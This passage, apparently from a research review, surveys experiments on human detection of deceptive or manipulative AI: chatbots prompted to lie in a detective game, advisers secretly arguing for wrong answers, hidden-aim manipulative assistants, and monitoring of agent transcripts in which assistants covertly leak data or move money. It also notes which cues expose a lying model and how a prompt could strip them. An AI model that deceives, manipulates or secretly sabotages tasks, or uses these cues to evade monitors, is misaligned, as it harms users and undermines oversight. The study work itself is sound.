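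One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. Levine recommends relying on this kind of evidence. The AI had seen the same exchange about New Orleans but did not use it. Outside the game, detection is easier in one important respect, because a person who doubts a message from a friend can ask about a shared memory. But an impostor with the friend's message archive might know the answer.

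### AI teammates nobody announced

Judges in a standard Turing test are looking for a machine, unlike people who meet covert bots on public forums. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose participants were not looking for one either. The researchers put 905 people into teams of three for a ten-minute text discussion. Some teams were entirely human, while others contained one or two AI agents with ordinary names and instructions never to reveal what they were. The task was to rank survival equipment, debate a dilemma about self-driving cars or invent a film plot.

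After the task, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled AI teammates as AI 30.8% of the time and human teammates as AI 27.6% of the time, so the first figure alone would overstate how well they could identify AI. These rates give a d′ of about 0.09, less than half the average for detecting human lies.

Both rates also come from answers to a question that raised the possibility that a teammate was an AI. The experiment did not measure how many people had wondered about this beforehand.

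Yan and colleagues gave the agents one of two personas. Supportive agents encouraged people and sought agreement, while contrarian agents questioned and objected. The researchers measured the language of the chats with a standard word-counting program. Supportive agents scored 0.61 to 0.85 standard units higher than human teammates on measures that included positive tone and positive emotion. Contrarian agents were less positive than humans, by a similar amount or more.

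These differences are large compared with the best-supported cues to human lies, which have a *d* of about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet people were poor at recognising the agents, and detection did not vary significantly with the agents' persona. A likely reason is that people vary in tone too, so a difference that is clear across hundreds of conversations may be of little use in a single one. A participant who meets an unusually encouraging teammate called Stuart has no record of how Stuart normally writes, and some people are that encouraging.

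People still responded to the personas' tone without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced it. In teams of two humans and one AI, a contrarian agent made participants feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, as rated by researchers who didn't know which teams contained an AI. A supportive agent raised the quality of the discussion. These effects remained when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well participants had identified their teammates.

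### Identity and honesty

Turing test experiments don't establish that people who can't recognise a machine also can't recognise its lies, because the machine is deceptive in every game and always about whether it is human. A judge who identifies a machine by its repetitive phrasing, for example, may have found a sign of machine writing that would be just as common if the model were telling the truth.

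People who misjudge whether a partner is human may still detect its lies. A judge in a Turing test can rarely check what her partner says it had for lunch, so she has to rely on its manner and on how plausible its answers are. A car buyer who mistakes a dealer's chatbot for a person can still catch a false claim about a car's crash history by looking it up.

To measure whether people can detect a model's lies, a study needs a model that is honest only some of the time and judges who know from the start that it is a machine. Games in which people question two partners they know are machines come closer to this than Turing tests do.

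## Experiments in which people question an AI they know may lie

According to truth-default theory, people miss most lies because they aren't looking for any. Some recent experiments address this by asking people to judge an AI system that they know may be deceptive. Participants' accuracy still varies from below 50% to nearly 80%, depending on the task.

### The RogueAI game

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a detective game they ran for three days at an Italian-language science festival. The player questions two chatbots, knowing one may lie. Both run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and neither has access to the other's conversation. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions, then decides which one to "shut off".

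There were three scenarios:

- Someone has sent an insulting email from the festival's account. The guilty chatbot exploited a security flaw to send it, while the innocent one was running routine checks.
- Someone has used a university's stolen banking passwords to buy parts for a small supercomputer. The innocent chatbot had shut down because of a malfunction, which embarrasses it, and its prompt says to mention this only if the player asks about that period.
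- Someone has stolen secret research. The innocent chatbot is a superhero and the guilty one is a villain impersonating that superhero.

The prompt instructs the chatbot to deceive, but it permits lies without requiring them. Questioners therefore cannot use the solution to the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies while the other never does. Asking either guard what the other would say reveals the answer because the liar must always lie, but a RogueAI chatbot can answer such a question truthfully if that seems more convincing.

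Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed sessions (56.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 61%), which is slightly better than guessing. The interval assumes that every session had a different player, but people could replay the game, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

The average d′ for human lies implies almost the same accuracy, 57%, when someone chooses between one lie and one truth. The match is partly coincidence, because RogueAI's players could also ask questions and compare several answers.

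Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared human and model deceivers more directly, using the party game Mafia, in which a secret group tries to avoid exposure. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, read the transcripts of 28 games between people and 35 games between GPT-4o agents, and identified the mafia less accurately in the games between agents. The models may have deceived better, but the innocent players in those games were models too and may have given the detector fewer clues. A person reading the transcripts might also have judged them differently.

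### What players asked

RogueAI's players asked 5.5 questions on average. Those who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, about the same as everyone else, so there is no sign that longer interrogations helped. But extra questions may still have been useful, because players chose when to stop, and those who found a case difficult may have asked more.

In 37% of sessions, the player accused a chatbot directly, for example by saying it was lying. Players were right in 50.6% of these sessions and 60.2% of the others. If accusations made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Candussio and colleagues propose that accusers had already settled on a suspect and gave that chatbot a chance to deny the charge convincingly. Players who were struggling might also have been more likely to accuse a chatbot.

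An innocent chatbot and a guilty one will both answer no to "Are you the culprit?", so the question is not diagnostic in Levine's sense.

Asking about details of the case, such as times and access logs, also showed no sign of helping. Players did this in 43% of sessions and were right in 52.8% of them, compared with 59.5% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both chatbots knew the shared facts of the case, and the player had no log to compare their answers with. If the guilty chatbot claimed to have been running routine checks all evening, the player could not check that against anything outside the conversation.

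Candussio and colleagues found that the most common strategy, used in 65% of sessions, was to ask both chatbots nearly the same questions. This strategy was not significantly related to accuracy. Players asked a question like the one in the riddle in only 7% of sessions, and they were right in 57% of those.

Accuracy was 59.9% in the email scenario, 55.4% in the password scenario and 46.7% in the superhero scenario. Candussio and colleagues suggest that lies about an identity as well as an event may be harder to detect, but the differences between scenarios were not statistically significant.

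### Clues in the chatbots' wording

The two chatbots did write differently. Candussio and colleagues measured simple features of 2,269 answers. They treated 19 Italian expressions of uncertainty, such as *forse* ("perhaps"), as hedges.

| Average per answer | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedges | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
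| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All the differences except that for ellipses were statistically significant, but the tests treated answers from the same session as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The deceptive chatbot put questions to the detective three times as often, which may have moved the conversation away from its own actions.

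A player can learn little from one answer. A player who saw a single answer and called it deceptive only if it contained a hedge would be right about 30% of the time with the deceptive chatbot and 83% of the time with the truthful one. The average is 56.6%, which happens to match the players' actual score.

Combining clues works much better. Candussio and colleagues trained a classifier on four features of each chatbot's answers (length, hedges, question marks and ellipses) and on the differences between the two chatbots in these features. They split the sessions into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. It picked the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. The difference in question marks contributed most, followed by the difference in hedges. Simply picking the chatbot that wrote less was right 60.8% of the time, though its lead over the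 players is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Whether players could have used them

The comparison favours the classifier, so the gap of 19 percentage points may not mean that players overlooked an obvious clue. The classifier learned from more than 300 sessions labelled with the right answer. Players learned who was guilty only after giving their verdict, and nobody had told them what to look for. They could not have known beforehand whether the liar would write more or less, and they might even have taken a question back as friendly interest.

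The classifier was also trained and tested on the same three scenarios, with the same model and prompts, and the prompts may have produced some of the clues. In the email scenario, the guilty chatbot had instructions to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the detective asked how it sent the email, and asking a question back is an easy way to do that. The innocent chatbot's prompt described transparency as its strength. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise that a chatbot was following the instruction to "divert", rather than anything common to deceptive models. Training it on two scenarios and testing it on the third would be a better check, and testing it on another model with different instructions would be better still.

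Both prompts also said that the detective would permanently shut off the chatbot judged guilty, and that the chatbot's survival depended on persuading the detective to choose the other one. The innocent chatbot was therefore also trying to be believed, like a truthful person under suspicion. This may have made the two harder to tell apart than an ordinary honest assistant and a deceptive one.

The players were festival visitors of various ages who used a shared computer and played in Italian. They may have cared less about the result than someone with money at stake. The chatbots could also read their answers aloud, and hedges are harder to count in speech than in writing.

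The results show that the conversations contained more useful information than players extracted from them, but not why. Players may have ignored the hedges, or noticed but misread them. Researchers could find out by measuring how closely players' verdicts followed each feature, as Hartwig and Bond did for human lies.

Trained classifiers also do well on human lies. They averaged 74.4% in a 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues, cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). The gap in RogueAI is therefore not evidence that people are especially bad at judging machines.

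Advising users to distrust a chatbot that hedges and asks questions could easily backfire, because an honest chatbot should hedge when it is uncertain and a good one asks questions when a request is unclear. Whoever writes a deceptive chatbot's prompt could also remove both signs by telling it to answer confidently and never reply with a question. Before anyone teaches these signs, an experiment should test whether learning them helps people detect deception when both the model and the scenario are new to them.

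### Questioning an adviser

Most users want to know whether an answer is correct, rather than which of two chatbots is guilty. Research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, includes experiments closer to that situation. In *consultancy*, a person questions a single AI adviser instructed to argue for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In *debate*, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers.

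Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each person gave an initial verdict, discussed the claim with GPT-4o over three rounds, and gave a final verdict. GPT-4o argued for the correct side about half the time.

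Questioning it did not help. Accuracy was 61.4% before the conversation and 60.0% after it. A breakdown of the 448 sessions shows what happened:

| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 218 | 230 |
| Judge agreed with the adviser's side beforehand | 62% | 39% |
| Judge agreed with the adviser's side afterwards | 84% | 63% |

Agreement rose by 22 points when the adviser was right and 24 points when it was wrong. If agreeing with the adviser counts as a verdict of "true", the judges' d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.67. They became slightly better at telling right advisers from wrong ones, but much more willing to believe both, so their accuracy did not improve. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept that answer.

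The judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Judges who had questioned a single adviser scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always claiming to be 50% sure.

A second adviser arguing the other side made a clear difference. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the Brier score was 0.231.

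Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar scientific subjects. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned one adviser, and from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started well below chance. Its percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues therefore provide the stronger evidence that a second adviser helps.

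These judges had to decide which answer was correct, and they may have been less suspicious than RogueAI's players, who knew that one chatbot was guilty. But the result agrees with Levine's probing effect, in which questioning a speaker makes people more trusting without making them more accurate. An adviser can answer a sceptical question with another argument for the same side, while a rival has a reason to give the judge information that the first adviser left out.

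### Reading transcripts of deceptive assistants

People have done much better at some tasks that involve reading a conversation instead of taking part in it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people transcripts and asked, "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The transcripts came from three collections:

- In Hidden Agenda, the assistant posed as a helpful tutor. In the deceptive transcripts, it got the user to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address or run unreadable computer code.
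- In Web of Lies, the assistant discussed a factual question. In the deceptive transcripts, it argued for a wrong answer, and the user gave up a correct answer or became much less sure of it.
- In SHADE-Arena, the assistant carried out a task on a computer, such as booking travel or managing accounts. In the deceptive transcripts, it also completed a harmful task in secret, such as leaking private information.

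The judges were paid workers with some experience of evaluating AI. They could search the web, and at least three of them judged each transcript. Xu and colleagues removed the assistant's private reasoning and secret instructions from the transcripts because these would have made the task too easy. They also had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each transcript 20 times and used its most common answer.

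| Correct verdicts | Hidden Agenda | Web of Lies | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 77.8% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Majority of the people who judged each transcript | 83.3% | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 81.7% | 57.8% |
| Someone who always answers "yes" | about 64% | about 67% | about 67% |

The last row matters because about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a judge who called every assistant suspicious would have scored well above 50% without reading anything. Against that baseline, people showed real skill on Hidden Agenda, but their lead on Web of Lies is small enough to be uncertain. On SHADE-Arena, both people and GPT-5-mini did worse than a judge who always answered "yes" would have.

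People may have scored 43.8% on SHADE-Arena because they found most of the assistants' work normal, not because they judged the transcripts backwards. Someone who guessed, but said "suspicious" only about a third of the time, would get the same score. Separate accuracy figures for deceptive and innocent transcripts would settle this, but Xu and colleagues report only the combined figure.

The innocent transcripts also complicate the results. In SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as innocent if the assistant did not complete the harmful task. These could include failed attempts, and a judge who noticed one would have been marked wrong. In Hidden Agenda, Xu and colleagues made the innocent transcripts by cutting real conversations short and having GPT-4o-mini write the rest, including the user's messages. Judges might have found these easier to recognise because they read differently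 rather than because the tutor was honest.

Still, Hidden Agenda offers some support for truth-default theory. Every deceptive transcript recorded a user who did what the assistant wanted. The later judges were 77.8% accurate overall, so they must have found at least about 65% of the deceptive transcripts suspicious, even if they were right about every innocent one. People who had been asked to look for suspicious behaviour therefore noticed many attempts that had worked on the original users. However, the users may have had doubts and gone ahead anyway, since they were taking part in a study and had little to lose.

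### Help from another model

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of using GPT-5-mini to help people on the items where the model was least confident. Only 17 of these items in the final test were deception transcripts, so the results for deception are tentative.

In the first method, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final verdict. The method worked well for some other tasks, such as questions that required looking up several facts in turn.

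On deception it got all 17 transcripts wrong, although a majority of unassisted people had been right about nine of them. The paper's main text describes this as a gain of zero, but its appendix shows that accuracy itself was zero. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about topics like weeds and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all confidently, leaving nothing for the person to do.

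With Web of Lies, the model did check the false claim, but it asked people about sources and possible motives without asking whether the assistant was deceptive. Guessing on a yes-or-no question should be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the final answers no longer addressed the question. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues propose asking at each stage of a conversation whether the assistant's behaviour seems suspicious, but they have not yet tested the idea.

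The second method, called *top-2 assistance*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 17 deception transcripts, the share of correct individual judgements rose from 51% to 69%. In the cases where this help corrected the majority's verdict, the assistant had been deceptive, and the model's suggestion had led people to reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless.

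However, people also accept bad suggestions. Across all the subjects that Xu and colleagues tested, top-2 assistance raised accuracy by 17 points on items where GPT-5-mini's answer was right. Where its answer was wrong, the gain was only 5 points and not statistically significant. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The model's confidence was also not a useful guide to when people should trust it. On the deception transcripts, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

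Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about combining people and models, because they often made different mistakes. For 80% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, either the human majority or GPT-5-mini was right. That is only slightly above chance, since if two people answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least one of them would be right 75% of the time. The kinds of mistake they made are better evidence for combining them. People noticed schemes that resemble everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media, while GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine work, such as an incorrect sum of money.

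### What the judge could check

The range of results fits the idea that accuracy depends more on what a judge can check than on how the AI sounds. RogueAI's players had almost nothing to go on except the chatbots' own accounts, and they did only slightly better than guessing. A judge reading Web of Lies could look up the disputed fact. In Hidden Agenda, the transcript often contained the request that gave the tutor away. Steering a lesson towards a researcher's email address is odd, however pleasant the tutor sounds. People had more trouble with links that looked like educational material, where seeing the threat required technical knowledge.

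SHADE-Arena shows that people can miss an AI's harmful action even when they have the evidence. The transcript included the assistant's actions, but finding the harmful one could mean comparing every step with the original instructions, and judges had a suggested limit of ten minutes per transcript. An incorrect payment is easy to miss among dozens of correct ones, particularly for someone who doesn't know to check the payments.

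This explanation rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways, including the models, the judges and the share of deceptive cases. To test it directly, researchers could give half of RogueAI's players the email account's access log and leave the chatbots' prompts unchanged, so that only the available evidence differs. If checking evidence matters more than judging the chatbots' manner, those players should do much better than 57%.

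## Experiments in which people take advice from a misleading AI

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually has no particular reason to look for lies. In Levine's terms, she may never leave the truth-default state. To study this situation, researchers have secretly instructed AI advisers to argue for wrong answers or promote a harmful idea, then measured how far people followed the advice.

### Advisers with a record of being wrong

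In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn to distrust bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five questions with an adviser by text and answered those five again.

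In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. Its prompt assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer every time, and a mixed one did each twice. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched answers.

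In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which each student had been unsure about, 95% of those with a helpful adviser switched to its answer, as did 80% with a mixed adviser and 61% with an unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance, so even the unhelpful adviser, which had just been wrong all four times, had some influence.

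Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who were not told the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. On the last question, the helpful adviser persuaded 90% of students, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%.

Experiment 3 tested whether people are this easy to persuade when they feel sure. The last question was now one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line message giving an answer without reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

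| Adviser | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, helpful record | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, unhelpful record | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, helpful record | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, unhelpful record | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so a bad record probably didn't make the adviser more convincing. But it didn't make the adviser less convincing either when nobody confirmed the errors.

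Feedback protected people from the unhelpful adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow the helpful adviser when it was wrong. Of those who had seen the helpful adviser proved right four times, 67% then followed its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Similarly, if a car dealer's chatbot answers 99 questions correctly and lies about the crash, a buyer who checks its answers about fuel consumption may become more likely to believe the lie.

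Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and then falls rather than growing. That fits their data on people's first conversations, but the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that trust can also grow when an adviser's accuracy is confirmed, at least when people are sure of their own answer.

The students had little at stake. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the average conversation in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes. The researchers told them not to use outside sources and excluded anyone who reported doing so. The groups without feedback therefore show how people judge advice when they can't check it, although chatbot users at home often can.

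### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, when asked to rate on a seven-point scale how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the unhelpful adviser 4.0 and the helpful one 3.0. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet the unhelpful adviser was no less persuasive in the last conversation.

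According to truth-default theory, an apparent error should trigger suspicion, but these participants seem to have treated each error as an isolated mistake. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Even the participants who received feedback couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. At the end of Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that any false statements were honest mistakes and, separately, that someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them. For the unhelpful adviser, they rated honest mistakes 5.7 out of 7 and instructions to mislead 5.9. For the mixed adviser, both ratings were 4.9. Participants thought both explanations were more likely when the adviser made more errors, but they rated the two about equally.

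The participants had little evidence of whether the adviser was deceiving them. An adviser that was only guessing would get four two-option questions wrong in a row one time in 16, so four wrong answers suggested that it wasn't just guessing. But an honest adviser with a poor grasp of physics could also get all four wrong. The adviser's prompt would have settled the matter, but they couldn't see it. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake a system with its own goals for one that makes innocent errors, and respond with too little caution.

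### When true answers persuade better

A persuader has a *truth advantage* if it succeeds more often when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Neither experiment found a truth advantage on the last question. In Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when its answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that was not significant.

The result was different in first conversations. Across Experiments 1 and 2, the adviser persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that participants felt sure about for the early conversations and unsure about for the last.

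Data from all four experiments support this explanation. For someone who was 50% confident in their own answer, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point, and at 90% confidence it was about 17 points. Most of this increase came from confident people whose answers were right. The estimated chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose from 50% to 90%. For a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who know something about a subject have a basis for rejecting a bad argument, while those who know little can be persuaded of a right or a wrong answer.

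If a switch counts as a judgment that the adviser was telling the truth, participants' d′ was about 0.7 in first conversations but only 0.1 in last ones. The lower figure is less than half the average for detecting human lies. Chatbot users often ask about things they don't know, so their d′ may be closer to 0.1.

Confidence is also a poor guide to when to resist advice. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so this figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday life.

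One-line messages showed no truth advantage, even when people were confident. Discussion seems to have exposed some of the false answers, partly because GPT-4.5 occasionally abandoned a false answer and agreed with the participant, most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Across the experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Leaving out the concessions weakened the overall truth advantage, but its link with confidence remained. Users may not be able to count on newer models to concede, since GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in Experiment 4, never did so in 702 conversations.

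### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to argue for. People recruited online received advice from one or the other without being told which. They all received feedback, and the last question was again one they felt sure about. The table shows how often the adviser changed their minds on that question.

| Adviser | Helpful record | Mixed record | Arguing for a true answer | Arguing for a false answer |
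|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% |
| Human | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% |

In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, GPT-5 already persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not prevent this. When asked at the end, 94% of the people who had talked with GPT-5 correctly said it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as a person's.

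The truth advantage was clear for human advisers and borderline for GPT-5 (p = .06), but the two did not differ significantly, so it is too early to say that the advantage is smaller for models than for people.

Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the right one themselves, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the false answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false. But insincerity alone can't explain the pattern, because advisers who argued for a true answer after originally choosing the false one succeeded most often, at 74%.

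### Flattery

Jones and colleagues had a language model label 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for tactics such as flattery, mathematical arguments and appeals to authority, to find out which were associated with successful persuasion. They checked the model's labels against those of human raters.

When the AI adviser disagreed with the participant, flattery raised the odds of persuasion by a factor of 1.55. An adviser that would otherwise succeed 70% of the time would succeed about 78% of the time with flattery. Misleading statements were associated with a similar increase, though the raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

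Advisers might flatter people who are already starting to agree, which would produce the same association even if flattery had no effect. The researchers therefore looked only at the adviser's opening message and accounted for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, with a factor of 2.49. This is better evidence that flattery works, but only an experiment that randomly assigned flattery could establish it.

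Flattery was not a good sign that the adviser was wrong, however. Models flattered more when they agreed with the participant than when they disagreed. When they defended false answers rather than true ones, they used less mathematics, appealed less to scientific laws and more often acknowledged the participant's view, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but". Some of these differences probably reflect the subject matter, since only the side that is right can offer a correct calculation.

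GPT-5, the newer model, also flattered people less often than GPT-4.5 did on the same questions (in 8% of conversations, compared with 40%). But when it argued for false answers, it made misleading statements more often (84% against 66%). A user who relied on flattery as a warning would have missed most of these conversations.

In the first three experiments, people who scored higher on a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. People who claimed expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade than others, even though they answered more of the original questions correctly.

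### Deceptive explanations

The one-line messages in Experiment 3 were much less persuasive than conversations, which suggests that people respond to reasons as well as verdicts. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with 1,192 people. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

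A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, although the researchers selected the most coherent explanations.

The style of the explanations could not have helped participants much. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between the honest and deceptive explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

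Their claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones needs more caution. It is based on how far people moved their ratings, and someone who already doubts a false headline can't move her rating much when an honest AI agrees with her. Jones and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in the early conversations of Experiment 3, where confidence moved 53 points towards an adviser that disagreed with the participant and slightly away from one that agreed. Deceptive verdicts may have moved ratings further just because they contradicted people's views more often.

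The stimuli also contained at least one mistake. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

Logically invalid explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines, by 0.35 points, but validity made no significant difference to belief in true headlines. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. In the car example, "It has never crashed, because it passed its inspection" is invalid, since a repaired car can pass. Readers can check validity without outside information, but this won't expose a valid argument built on a false premise.

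People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no less affected by the deceptive verdicts. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Feeling informed also failed to protect the self-declared experts in the persuasion experiments.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also mislead people without defending a false answer. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as becoming dependent on the chatbot, sharing more personal data or spending more money. In others it had a beneficial aim or none.

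Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For someone asking about mental health apps, the statement was that paid tools generally work better than free practices. Fact-checking offers only limited protection against this kind of influence, because many of the statements were matters of opinion, which the assistant could promote without saying anything plainly false.

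Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, in either direction, but the typical change was near zero because some people's ratings changed a lot and many people's hardly changed. Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to apply several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs had changed, so detecting manipulative language is evidently a different task from identifying who has been influenced. The highest correlation was only 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. When GPT-4o had to predict the change itself from the conversation and the person's first rating, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes.

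A misleading AI may also use no special tactic that people could spot. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which assistants with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Assistants with only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those that also had explicit psychological strategies.

### Exposing the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapted the harmful version of this assistant to test whether warnings help. All 488 participants discussed a question with a manipulative agent, sending it seven to ten messages. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM warned after the agent's third reply that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative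 phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%.

Before revealing the agent's aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought it was, but do not report how many guessed correctly. Participants' ratings suggest that most people without DISARM did not realize the agent was misleading them. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.0 to the statement that the agent had good intentions and 4.3 to the statement that its advice was biased. People with DISARM gave averages of 3.5 and 5.6.

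How easily people notice manipulation depends partly on how blatant it is. An early version of the agent was so obvious that people in a pilot study of 12 often recognised its intent without help, and the researchers therefore made it subtler. A detection rate from the main study would have reflected the design of this agent more than how easily people notice manipulative chatbots in general.

The results also don't show how many people would notice an unlabelled promotion in a chatbot's answer. Some participants discussed topics on which the agent promoted paid products. One of them, who was using DISARM, asked the agent to "stop pushing the paid apps", but that person had already seen a warning.

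DISARM also used information that ordinary users don't have. Before each reply, the agent recorded the tactic and aim it planned to use, and the labels came from these records. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). If people who designed the study can't reliably identify the tactics by reading, a user has little chance of doing so.

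The experiment also can't show that DISARM made people better at telling manipulation from honest advice, because every participant had a manipulative agent. A false alarm about an honest agent might have made people reject good advice just as readily. It is also unclear whether the detailed explanations mattered, since a plain warning might have worked as well. Testing these two possibilities would require an honest agent and a group that received only the warning.

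Even with the warnings, people seldom challenged the agent's motives. They continued the conversation in 40% of their messages, disputed what it had written in 28%, and confronted it about manipulation or bias in fewer than 5%. People who resisted less moved further towards the agent's view, but confronting its intent was not related to the direction in which they moved. People who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so these data don't establish which response works best.

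### Advisers that nobody told to mislead

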